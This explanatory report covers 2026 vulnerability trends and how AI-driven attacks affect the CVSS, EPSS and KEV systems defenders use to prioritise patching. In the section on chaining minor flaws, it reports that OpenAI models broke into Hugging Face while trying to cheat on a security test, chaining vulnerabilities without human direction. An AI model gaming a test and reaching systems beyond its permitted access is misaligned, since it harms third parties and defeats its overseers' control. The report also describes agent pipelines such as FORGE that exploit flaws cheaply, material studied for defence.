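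Somebody also has to notice the attack. VulnCheck runs decoys, which are real vulnerable machines left for attackers to find, and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws there. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. In November 2026, VulnCheck and other organisations published more than 100 CVEs for OpenEMR, a free patient-records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks on VulnCheck's decoys came within a day. Over 23 days, attackers at twelve internet addresses made more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which was on CISA's list at the start of December.

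The median delay between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation is 80 days, so most of the flaws published in May and June that attackers will eventually use would not have been on VulnCheck's list by the end of June. VulnCheck warns that exploitation may yet catch up with publication.

Many break-ins involve no catalogued flaw, because an attacker who finds a password left in public does not need one. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer several companies' AI models reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

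Counts of published exploits are not a reliable measure of whether attacks have increased. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87 per cent of the total for 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 40 per cent higher than 2025's. But the most common reason for rejecting a submission was that it contained no exploit code, and the researchers see a lot of polished AI-written text with no substance.

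### The second half of the year

CVEs were published faster after June. VulnCheck's percentages imply about 35,000 in the first half of the year. Rosendahl (2026) counted more than 70,000 by the end of September in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, a Talos newsletter, and Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the total had reached 100,000 by 18 November. These counts give an average of about 190 new entries a day up to June, 380 a day from July to September and 600 a day after that. The 100,000 total is therefore believable, although the three sources may treat withdrawn or duplicate entries differently.

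The total number of CVEs is a poor guide to danger because each counts once, whether it concerns Windows or an obscure website add-on. VulnCheck links part of the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to companies that began to issue many more CVEs for WordPress plugins, which are such add-ons. Microsoft's monthly releases show that the total is only loosely connected to attacks. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), another Talos post, reports an average of about 100 vulnerabilities per release before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. According to Hinton, attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October ones. Talos expects the surge to end once AI has worked through the backlog of old code, as happened with an earlier class of flaws that researchers discovered in 2000 and largely cleared after 2005.

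Estimates of the growth in exploited flaws for this period differ too much to quote a single rate with confidence. Rosendahl found that CISA's list had grown 37 per cent in a year while CVEs grew 105 per cent. Since the list had already grown 30 per cent the year before, he saw no explosion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives Google's growth figure as almost 100 per cent. If Google is right, exploitation has nearly kept up with publication, and the falling share in VulnCheck's data may result from the delay.

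The evidence on how quickly attackers exploit flaws is no clearer. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). On VulnCheck's list, only 39 per cent of flaws had evidence of exploitation within a month, and 55 of the 495 were more than four years old. The companies must be tracking different sets of flaws, so the gap between their figures isn't evidence of a trend. Rapid7 also found AI in 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Investigators can easily miss AI that an attacker used before the attack, so the true share is probably higher.

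The NCSC's statements changed over the autumn. In September, according to Martin, software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not observed a matching increase in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

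*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using AI agents built on software designed for testing defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. One of these programs was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, and thought the tools did not let a typical attacker do anything previously out of reach. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

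This is the best direct evidence that attackers have responded to lower costs, but it includes no numbers. The NCSC published no count from before September for comparison, and organisations may be reporting AI more often because they have learnt to look for it. The evidence does fit the theory that cheaper attacks should first lead to more attempts on familiar weaknesses. The agency's example, a forgotten key that AI can find in minutes, would not have appeared on any list of exploited CVEs.

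### Risk per flaw and risk per organisation

Attackers can become less likely to exploit any given flaw while the organisations that run the software become more likely to suffer an attack. The number of exploited flaws is the number of flaws multiplied by the share that attackers exploit. In VulnCheck's figures, there are 1.45 times as many flaws and the share is about 0.76 times as large, which produces the 10 per cent rise (1.45 × 0.76 = 1.10).

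Suppose that one firm's software contains one in 45 of the world's exploited flaws, and that each of these has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a break-in. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one break-in over the half-year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of exploited flaws in the firm's software. The flaw counts in the table follow from VulnCheck's percentages, and the rest is invented. In the last column, attackers use each flaw against twice as many organisations, so the chance per flaw rises to 2 per cent.

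| | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | First half of 2026, with wider attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CVEs | 24,400 | 35,400 | 35,400 |
| Newly exploited flaws | 450 | 495 | 495 |
| Exploited flaws as a share of new CVEs | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws in the firm's software | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Firm's chance of a break-in | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.9% |

Between the first two columns, the risk per flaw falls by about a quarter, but the firm's risk still rises slightly. The last column has the same number of exploited flaws as the one before it, so VulnCheck's list would be the same for both, but the firm's risk almost doubles. Finding out which column describes 2026 requires counts of victims, which are much harder to get than counts of flaws.

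How soon attackers exploit a flaw also matters. In 2025, the median time to the first known attack on an exploited flaw was 120 days, so a firm that took 100 days to install each patch would have fixed more than half of these flaws before the first known attack. With a median of 80 days, it would be too late for more than half.

### Which failures have appeared

Base rates have already shifted. The number of exploited flaws per 1,000 published fell from 27 in late 2023 to about 14 in early 2026. A security team still using the 2023 rate would overestimate the likelihood that any given flaw will be exploited, but its estimate of the firm's total risk, if based on the same years, might well be too low. Raising every old likelihood would correct the second error and worsen the first. The NCSC responded to AISI's Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability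 demands a response* (2026), and KBY Technologies reports the agency's view that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

The lists show that attackers leave almost all flaws alone, so a likelihood term that could pick out the few they use would save defenders more work in 2026 than it did in 2023. Severity ratings have become less useful for setting priorities, because the number of highly rated flaws has surged. It is less certain whether attackers are as selective about organisations. Agents that search exhaustively and cheaply could make every exposed network a likely target, and no published count would yet reveal it.

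Evidence of correlated attacks is suggestive at most. Clinics that ran unpatched copies of OpenEMR in November all had the same flaws, and a dozen internet addresses accounted for all the attacks that VulnCheck recorded. The Astra models' record on Zero Energy also suggests correlation, because a model that succeeds in every run against one network would probably succeed against every copy of it. Many real networks share software and settings, though they are not copies of each other.

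There is very little evidence on how attackers have responded. A third of VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws were in website management systems such as WordPress, a larger share than in the past. Attackers may have moved to these systems from better-defended targets, but the rise may equally come from better reporting, since Patchstack, a WordPress security company, was the first to report 70 of the 495 flaws.

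## CVSS: the discount for difficult attacks

The severity ratings that surged in 2026 come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 or more counts as high and 9.0 or more as critical. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports teams responding to computer break-ins, owns the system. The software's maker usually works out the score, and many security teams use it to decide what to repair first.

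In its guide to CVSS version 3.1, FIRST (2019) explained that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk, as people had been doing. The score that most people see, the base score, depends only on features of the flaw that stay the same over time and in every organisation. People often describe CVSS as a risk score anyway. An opinion article in TechRadar, by a director at the security company Black Duck, describes it as scoring both impact and likelihood and argues that AI has made the likelihood part wrong, but that description doesn't fit the base score.

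The article is still partly right. A flaw that is hard to exploit gets a lower base score, and difficulty matters to a defender mostly because it deters attackers.

### How difficulty lowers the score

In version 3.1, the base score is the sum of two numbers, impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. (The formula changes slightly if the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable system's own security boundary.) The second number is

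exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor has a fixed set of weights.

| Factor | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector: where the attacker has to be | Anywhere on the network 0.85, a neighbouring network 0.62, on the machine itself 0.55, physically present 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required: what access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, an ordinary account 0.62, an administrator's account 0.27 |
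| User interaction: whether a user has to do something | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |

Impact depends on how far an attack exposes data, alters it or stops the system working. Each of these losses has a weight of 0.56 if it is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The formula is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet take over a server completely, without an account or a user's help. The losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. If the attack complexity is low, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8 and is rated critical. If the complexity is high, exploitability falls to 2.22 and the score falls to 8.1, which is rated high.

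A high attack complexity rating cuts the exploitability sub-score by 43 per cent but the overall score by only 17 per cent, because the CVSS formula adds impact and exploitability. An expected loss multiplies severity by probability, so an attack that never happens contributes nothing. In CVSS, a flaw that allows a complete takeover scores at least 6.0, even if the attacker needs physical access to the machine, an administrator's account and a user's help.

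A working group at FIRST sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with Deloitte to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. The weights are therefore not probabilities either, and the 0.44 reflects what experts thought before 2019 about difficult attacks.

A discount of 1.7 points can still matter a lot. If a firm repairs critical flaws within a week and high ones within a month, a flaw rated high instead of critical because of its complexity gives an attacker about three more weeks. But the discount makes no difference for a complete takeover under payment card industry rules, which require merchants to show that they have no flaw scoring 4.0 or more, because the impact alone puts the score above 4.0.

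### When AI can do the difficult part

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives a higher score to vulnerabilities that can be exploited over a network because more people can attack that way than can get physical access to a device. This is a judgement about likelihood inside a severity score. AI does not change it much, because AI cannot give a distant attacker physical access.

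FIRST defines high attack complexity as a dependence on "conditions beyond the attacker's control", which the attacker must invest "some measurable amount of effort" to overcome. FIRST adds in a footnote that the definition does not specify how much effort. Analysts must also ignore the attacker's knowledge and capabilities when they score a flaw. An obstacle that once took an expert a month to overcome and now takes a model an hour therefore still counts as high complexity, and the flaw still scores 8.1.

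Cheap AI weakens the reason for discounting difficult attacks, though it does not make the official score wrong by its own definition. The effect depends on the obstacle to the attack, and FIRST lists several very different ones.

| Obstacle | What the attacker needs | Does AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Protections built into software to make exploits harder | Skilled exploit writing | Yes, more with each new model |
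| A race condition, where the attack works only if two events happen in the right order | Many attempts | Yes, though simple scripts already did |
| A secret, such as a key shared by two computers | Usually another successful attack | Only if it makes that other attack easier |
| A position on the network between the victim and the service | Control of a machine on the route | Only if it makes that other attack easier |

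An attacker who has a 1 per cent chance of winning a race condition on each attempt has a 95 per cent chance of winning at least once in 300 attempts. The main obstacle to repeated attempts is that failures may crash the program or alert the defender. Protections against exploits used to be a more serious barrier because few people could bypass them. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview are the best evidence that this barrier is weakening. However, long random keys are still just as hard to guess.

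The discount therefore still makes sense when an attack requires a secret or a particular network position, but much less when it requires writing an exploit or making repeated attempts. Version 3.1 gives all four the same weight of 0.44, so a defender has to read the description of the flaw to know which kind of difficulty it involves.

### Version 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) acknowledges a version of this problem. The old attack complexity metric applied the same penalty for getting past exploit protections as for repeating an attack until it won a race, though the first is much harder. Version 4.0 therefore splits the metric in two. Attack complexity now covers obstacles built for security, such as exploit protections and secret keys. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise from how the system runs, such as races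 and network position.

Splitting attack difficulty into two metrics, attack complexity and attack requirements, records more about each flaw, but each metric still mixes obstacles that AI lowers with obstacles it leaves alone. The extra detail may not change the score either. In an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, high attack complexity lowers a score from 8.7 to 7.7, and adding attack requirements leaves it at 7.7.

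Updating the discounts would also be harder than changing a weight, because version 4.0 has no equivalent of the one-line exploitability formula. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets, asked experts which of two sets was more severe, and ranked the sets with the method that chess federations use to rate players. If AI changes which attacks are difficult, experts would have to compare the sets again.

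CVSS does contain a true likelihood term, exploit maturity, though most published scores leave it out. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), it "measures the likelihood of the vulnerability being attacked". Its value is "Attacked" if somebody has reported an attack or a tool for making one is available, "Proof-of-Concept" if exploit code is public but nobody has reported an attack, and "Unreported" if there is no sign of either. The organisation that runs the software has to fill this in. If it does not, the calculation assumes the worst case, "Attacked", so the metric can only lower a score.

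Version 3.1 had a similar metric, but its largest discount was 9 per cent, which lowered a score of 9.8 to 9.0. The discount in version 4.0 can be far larger. In another example from the implementation guide, a firm's own defences lower a flaw's score to 5.4, and the absence of any reported exploit lowers it further to 2.0.

FIRST recommends applying this discount because fewer than 6 per cent of known vulnerabilities have working exploits. When exploits took weeks of skilled work, the absence of a report was good evidence that no exploit existed. It is weaker evidence when a model can write an exploit overnight and the attacker has no reason to publish it, which is an example of base-rate drift. The discount was still reasonable in the first half of 2026, when attackers left nearly all flaws alone, but it depends on that continuing. A team that uses only base scores avoids the problem but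 has to treat many more flaws as urgent.

### Minor flaws in combination

CVSS rates one flaw at a time, but an attacker can use several in a row. In an example from FIRST, flaw A lets somebody with an ordinary account on a computer take it over completely, and its metrics give a score of 7.8. Flaw B lets an outsider run programs on the computer, with limited effects and only if a user does something to help. It scores 6.3. An outsider can use B to get in and then A to take over. Combining B's exploitability (2.84) with A's impact (5.87) gives the pair a score of 8.8.

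Flaw A got a lower score because the attacker needs an account, but flaw B gives the attacker the equivalent of one. A firm that urgently repairs everything scoring 8.0 or more would leave both flaws open. If the cut-off were 7.0, the firm would repair A, which would break the chain.

Analysts may publish a combined score for flaws that can be used together, but FIRST offers this only as guidance, and someone has to notice the combination. A network with 1,000 flaws has 999,000 ordered pairs and nearly a billion ordered triples. Almost all of them are useless to an attacker, but no human team could check them all, and until recently few attackers would have tried. Relying on low scores was safer than it looked partly because combining flaws took so much work.

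AI agents can do some of this work. In late July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test (Epoch AI, 2026). The models acted without human direction and chained at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across the two companies' systems. This is one incident, and it involved a model that criminals could not get.

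### Too many high scores

The number of severe vulnerabilities is also a problem for CVSS. Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project. The total was about 1,550 in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and about 2,500 in July, five times that record. An earlier version of the count (Epoch AI, 2026) put June at more than 3.5 times the record, but later revisions to old entries raised the record from about 440 to 490.

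As with the spring figures, some of the rise probably comes from more people looking for flaws. The counts also omit unpublished flaws, and Anthropic claims that its project alone has found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers all organisations, lists 7,995 high and critical flaws for November 2026, compared with 1,245 a year earlier. November 2025 was a quiet month, but the new figure is still 4.6 times the monthly average for the last three months of 2025. The 1,439 critical flaws alone outnumbered all the high and critical flaws of November 2025.

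The share of flaws with a high or critical score changed much less, from 41 to 46 per cent. CVSS therefore sorts flaws into levels about as well as before, but security teams' time has not grown with the number of flaws. There are only 11 possible critical scores, from 9.0 to 10.0, so in November an average of about 130 flaws shared each one. A team that started at the top of the list would need something other than the score to choose among them. No firm runs all of this software, but a large one may run enough of it to have the same problem.

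### The National Vulnerability Database

Fewer of these flaws now get an independent assessment. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, previously aimed to analyse every CVE, adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. On 15 April 2026, it announced that it would do this only for CVEs that met certain criteria, and would still list the rest but label them "Lowest Priority" (NIST, 2026).

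The reason was the volume of submissions, which rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any previous year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. It moved the unanalysed CVEs published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". At the rate of publication in November 2026, analysing as many CVEs as in 2025 would cover less than two and a half months of new ones.

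According to AlgeriaTech, NIST still gives priority to three groups: flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a presidential order, which includes products that control networks or have special access to data. The first criterion depends on attacks that have already happened. The other two depend on where the software runs and what it can do, so they should hold up better as attacks get cheaper. They offer less help to users of obscure programs, which AI may make more attractive to attackers. NIST concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact CVEs, and lets users request an analysis by email.

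NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE had already provided one. This avoids duplicate work, but defenders lose a second opinion on, for example, whether an attack is really complex. When the submitter is the software's maker, it has an interest in a lower score.

### CVSS as a description

Defenders of CVSS can reasonably reply that it was never meant to set priorities alone. According to SecurityWeek, its main goal is to be a "deterministic and repeatable way to score the severity of vulnerabilities". A software maker cannot know where its customers will install a product. FIRST points out that the same equipment might sit in a secure government facility or provide public Wi-Fi at a music festival. The maker can give every customer the same worst-case description, and each can adjust it. FIRST publishes a separate estimate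 of the likelihood of an attack, called EPSS.

However, many organisations use only the base score. In *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, Mertens (2026) calls CVSS well designed but hard to use for deciding what to investigate first. He notes that an unexploited 9.8 vulnerability in an obscure program is less dangerous than a 6.5 that criminals are chaining with other flaws to spread ransomware.

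The description remains useful even where the discount is out of date, because every score comes with a line of text that records the value chosen for each metric. A defender can find all the flaws with high attack complexity, check what makes each attack difficult, and recalculate the scores. If the only obstacle is an exploit protection that a model can get past, the defender can change "high" to "low" and treat the 8.1 as a 9.8.

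## EPSS and KEV: predicting attacks from past attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published daily by FIRST, estimates the probability that somebody will exploit each vulnerability in the public catalogue in the wild within the next 30 days. Unlike CVSS, EPSS does not measure severity. CISA's KEV list only records flaws that attackers have already used. Both depend on past attacks, which are a good guide to future ones only while attackers keep behaving as they did.

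### How EPSS makes a forecast

Work on EPSS began in 2018, and FIRST has published daily scores since January 2021. Empirical Security, co-founded by one of the system's creators, now maintains the model. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the first version used only 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet. It estimated the chance of exploitation in the first year after disclosure, according to *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026), using logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. Versions 2 and 3 combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. By 2023 the model used about 1,500 variables.

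From the accounts in Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues' *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) and Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues' *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), a forecast takes roughly four steps:

1. Gather facts about every CVE, such as the software's maker, the flaw's age, its CVSS metrics, mentions online, and whether exploit code is public.
2. Gather records of attacks. Sensors such as intrusion detectors and decoy machines report which flaws attackers tried to use, and when.
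3. Train the model to recognise the combinations of facts that tended to come before an attack.
4. Apply the model to today's facts, then adjust its output so that attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws with a score of 10 per cent.

The adjustment in the last step is called calibration.

EPSS scores can change quickly. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-68613, published on 19 December 2025, whose score was 3.5 per cent after a week and 63.8 per cent after 30 days. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 11 March, 52 days after the higher score. EPSS may still have been reacting to attacks already under way rather than giving early warning, because the date of a KEV entry is not the date of the first attack.

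### Coverage and efficiency

The makers of EPSS use three measures to judge a rule for choosing which flaws to repair. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects.

When Empirical Security released EPSS version 4 in March 2025, it compared two rules on about 239,000 CVEs, using the attacks its sensors recorded over the following 30 days. One rule was to fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more, and the other was to fix every flaw above an EPSS threshold that gave about the same coverage. The numbers of flaws in the table are calculated from the company's percentages.

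| | CVSS 7.0 or more | EPSS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 50.7% | 6% |
| Flaws to repair | 121,000 | 14,300 |
| Efficiency | 6% | 47% |
| Exploited flaws repaired | about 7,000 | about 7,000 |
| Coverage | 74.6% | about the same |

A team that picked half of all flaws at random would fix half of the exploited ones. Dividing a rule's coverage by its effort therefore shows how it compares with chance. The CVSS rule is about 1.5 times as good as chance and the EPSS rule about 12 times as good.

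Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on data from 4 May 2026. Guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. The company doesn't name the measure, but its description fits the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average efficiency as a team works down the list. For example, if attackers exploit only the flaws ranked first and fourth, efficiency is 100 per cent at the first exploited flaw and 50 per cent (two out of four) at the second, so the score is the average, 0.75.

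On a long list, guessing scores about the same as the share of flaws that attackers exploit, so a guessing score of 0.025 means that attackers exploited about one flaw in 40 during the test period. If they came to exploit half of all flaws, guessing would score 0.5, and a model that scored 0.633 would be of little use. The measure also depends only on the order of the list, so halving every probability would not change it. The rise to 0.633 is therefore evidence that version 5 ranks flaws better, but it doesn't show whether a flaw with a 10 per cent score has a 10 per cent chance of being exploited.

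### What gets a flaw onto the KEV list

According to the security blog myseq, CISA adds a flaw to its KEV list only if the flaw has a CVE number, there is clear evidence of active exploitation, and a patch or other remedy exists. US federal agencies have to act on the list, and many companies follow it by choice.

Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* counts more than 17,700 CVEs with recorded exploitation, about ten times as many as CISA lists in KEV. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because a sensor can record any attempt to use a flaw while CISA requires clear evidence. The rest probably reflects attacks that CISA has not heard about or confirmed, perhaps including those on OpenEMR. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) proposed filling the gap with a metric for the likelihood that somebody has already observed exploitation of a flaw, partly because EPSS "has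 known inaccurate values".

A KEV entry is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but a flaw's absence from the list does little to show that it is safe. Cheap attacks would make the list longer, but it has fewer than 2,000 entries and could grow a lot before it became too long to use.

### Attacks that the sensors miss

EPSS is trained only on attacks that its sensors record. An attacker who scans the whole internet will eventually hit a decoy sensor, but a spy who breaks into one ministry may never touch one. EPSS will therefore underrate flaws that attackers use quietly against a few victims.

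Hellsten and colleagues give an example from industry. Devices in electricity substations have very low EPSS scores, because criminals would find attacks on them hard to turn into money. To get more useful figures for a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015, they extended the forecast from 30 days to a year:

annual probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

Here p is the EPSS score. A score of 1 per cent gives an 11.5 per cent probability of exploitation over a year. The formula assumes that the score stays constant, which they call naive, and it cannot correct a score that is too low. Low scores are accurate for attacks by criminals but could be far too low for attacks by a saboteur.

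*EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025), by the security research group SCADA StrangeLove, tested EPSS against the 245 flaws that CISA added to its KEV list in 2025. Only about 83 per cent of them had a score at the time of the decision. Patching everything that scored 1 per cent or more would have caught about a third of the 245, and a 10 per cent threshold would have caught about a fifth. MongoBleed, a flaw in the database program MongoDB, scored close to zero although attackers were exploiting it. The post's figures need some caution, because it also describes the 10 per cent threshold as missing half of the list, which contradicts catching a fifth.

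Koscinski and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,226 KEV entries, using each flaw's highest monthly EPSS score before CISA listed it. Only 19.9 per cent of the flaws had reached a score of 50 per cent, and 8.3 per cent had reached 90 per cent, while 22.4 per cent had no score. They concluded that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor.

These results show that EPSS seldom gives a confident warning, but not that its probabilities are wrong. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1 per cent chance of exploitation and EPSS scores them all correctly, attackers will still exploit about 100 of them, all with low scores. Checking the probabilities also requires counting the low-scoring flaws that nobody attacked, which a study that starts from the KEV list leaves out.

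### Equal budgets

In their main study, Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, a decision tree called SSVC, and the Exploitability Index, a model that scores flaws from their written descriptions. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 under all four systems. Thirteen of the 600 were on the KEV list. CVSS gave 12 of those 13 a score of 7.0 or more, while EPSS scored nine of them below 10 per cent and had no score for three.

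This result is weaker evidence for CVSS than it appears, because the CVSS rule selected more than half of the 600 flaws, and picking that many at random would catch about seven of the 13. EPSS put only four flaws in its top three occupied bands. The comparison also disadvantaged EPSS because Koscinski and colleagues took all the scores on 9 July 2024, the day of the last Microsoft release, when 142 of the flaws had no score yet.

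Martinuz and Ceravolo made the comparison fairer by letting both systems choose the same share of flaws. They took the flaws published in two periods, reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, and had each system choose 5 per cent of the flaws. They then counted how many of the chosen flaws CISA added to its list over the next 180 days. Using the old scores matters because attacks prompt online discussion, so later scores can include information about the very attacks they are meant to predict. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) identifies this as a fault in many tests of exploit prediction.

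| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws chosen by each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to the KEV list | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by guessing, on average | 2 | 0.6 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |

The CVSS results depend heavily on how ties are broken. In 2025, so many flaws scored 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule, earliest publication first, filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. With other choices among the tied flaws, CVSS would have caught between three and nine exploited ones, so EPSS clearly did better. In early 2026, CVSS could have caught from one to five, which makes the result a draw.

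EPSS caught 40 per cent of the later KEV entries in 2025 and 3 of 11 (27 per cent) in early 2026. This is weak evidence of decline, because if the true rate were still 40 per cent, EPSS would catch three or fewer out of 11 about three times in ten. When Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test with scores from the seventh day after publication, EPSS caught 23 of 60 entries in 2025 and 6 of 16 in early 2026, which is 38 per cent both times.

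Only 0.8 per cent of the flaws that EPSS flagged in 2025 went on to the KEV list, whereas EPSS's makers reported an efficiency of 47 per cent in their own test. The makers counted all the exploitation that their sensors detected, against flaws of any age, while Martinuz and Ceravolo counted only new entries on the much shorter KEV list. A team should decide which kind of attack it is worried about before deciding how much to trust EPSS.

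### Attacks that come before the score

Many attacks begin before EPSS has much data to work with. Of the flaws published in the 2025 period, CISA listed 92 within 30 days and another 40 in the following 180 days. For early 2026 the figures were 33 and 11. Martinuz and Ceravolo rightly left the early entries out of their test, since nobody needs a forecast for a flaw already on the list. But a team that waited 30 days for the score to settle would have been too late for about seven in ten of the flaws CISA listed.

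Scores from the first week help a little. On the seventh day after publication, selecting flaws by either EPSS or CVSS score caught 10 of the 22 from the 2025 period that CISA would list between the eighth and thirtieth days.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that 42 per cent of recent flaws that attackers exploited within a day had an EPSS score below 10 per cent. Flaws with higher scores tended to be exploited slightly later, though the correlation was weak (0.15). Both figures cover only exploited flaws, so they don't measure how well EPSS separates exploited flaws from the rest.

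In *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, the security company Nucleus studied 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to KEV between October 2025 and March 2026. Their EPSS scores moved 121 times more after the listing than before it. The sample is small and Nucleus sells vulnerability-management software, but the result is plausible because EPSS responds to evidence of attacks, and a KEV listing is public evidence of them.

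The delay before EPSS gets the evidence it needs mattered less when attackers took months to start using a new flaw. If AI lets more of them start within days, more attacks will happen before that evidence arrives.

### Exploits on demand

Public exploit code raises a flaw's EPSS score, because publishing an exploit gives many more attackers the means to use the flaw. The absence of public code is less reassuring if AI can write an exploit on demand, and the CVSS discount for unreported exploits has the same problem.

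*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) uses a system of AI agents to test how easily AI can exploit known flaws. One agent collects public information about a flaw, and another builds a small web application containing the actual vulnerable software package. Two more agents plan and carry out the attack, and a separate model grades the result from 0 (no evidence of exploitation) to 3 (full compromise).

Shaikh ran FORGE on 603 flaws in open-source software. It built a working application for 424 of them and triggered the flaw in 409, or 68 per cent of the total. In 328 cases the attack went further, for example by stealing data or running code. The average cost was $1.50 per flaw. At that price, trying all the roughly 48,000 flaws published in 2025 would cost about $72,000.

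The success rate hardly varied with the EPSS score.

| EPSS score | Flaws that FORGE exploited |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 68.0% |
| 1% to 10% | 67.7% |
| 10% or more | 62.5% |

The flat results do not show that EPSS has failed, because EPSS forecasts what attackers will do, while FORGE measures what a machine can do in favourable conditions. The test applications had none of the firewalls or other defences that protect real companies. The design also left little variation for a score to predict, because the attack worked 96.5 per cent of the time once FORGE had built an application, so most failures came from the building stage. Only about 32 of the 603 flaws had an EPSS score of 10 per cent or more, and all 603 came from one dataset.

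FORGE weakens one reason to expect attackers to ignore a low-scoring flaw, which is that nobody has written an exploit for it. If exploits cost a few dollars each, attackers will choose flaws for other reasons, such as how many machines they can reach and what those machines are worth. EPSS can learn some of those reasons from past attacks, but it will have to give less weight to whether exploit code is public.

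Public exploit code is also becoming a noisier signal because of the empty AI-written submissions that VulnCheck's researchers described. Shaikh notes that EPSS uses the existence of exploit code without checking that the code works. In version 5, Empirical Security improved how EPSS classifies published exploits, which should help it filter out fakes. The change doesn't help with exploits that attackers keep private.

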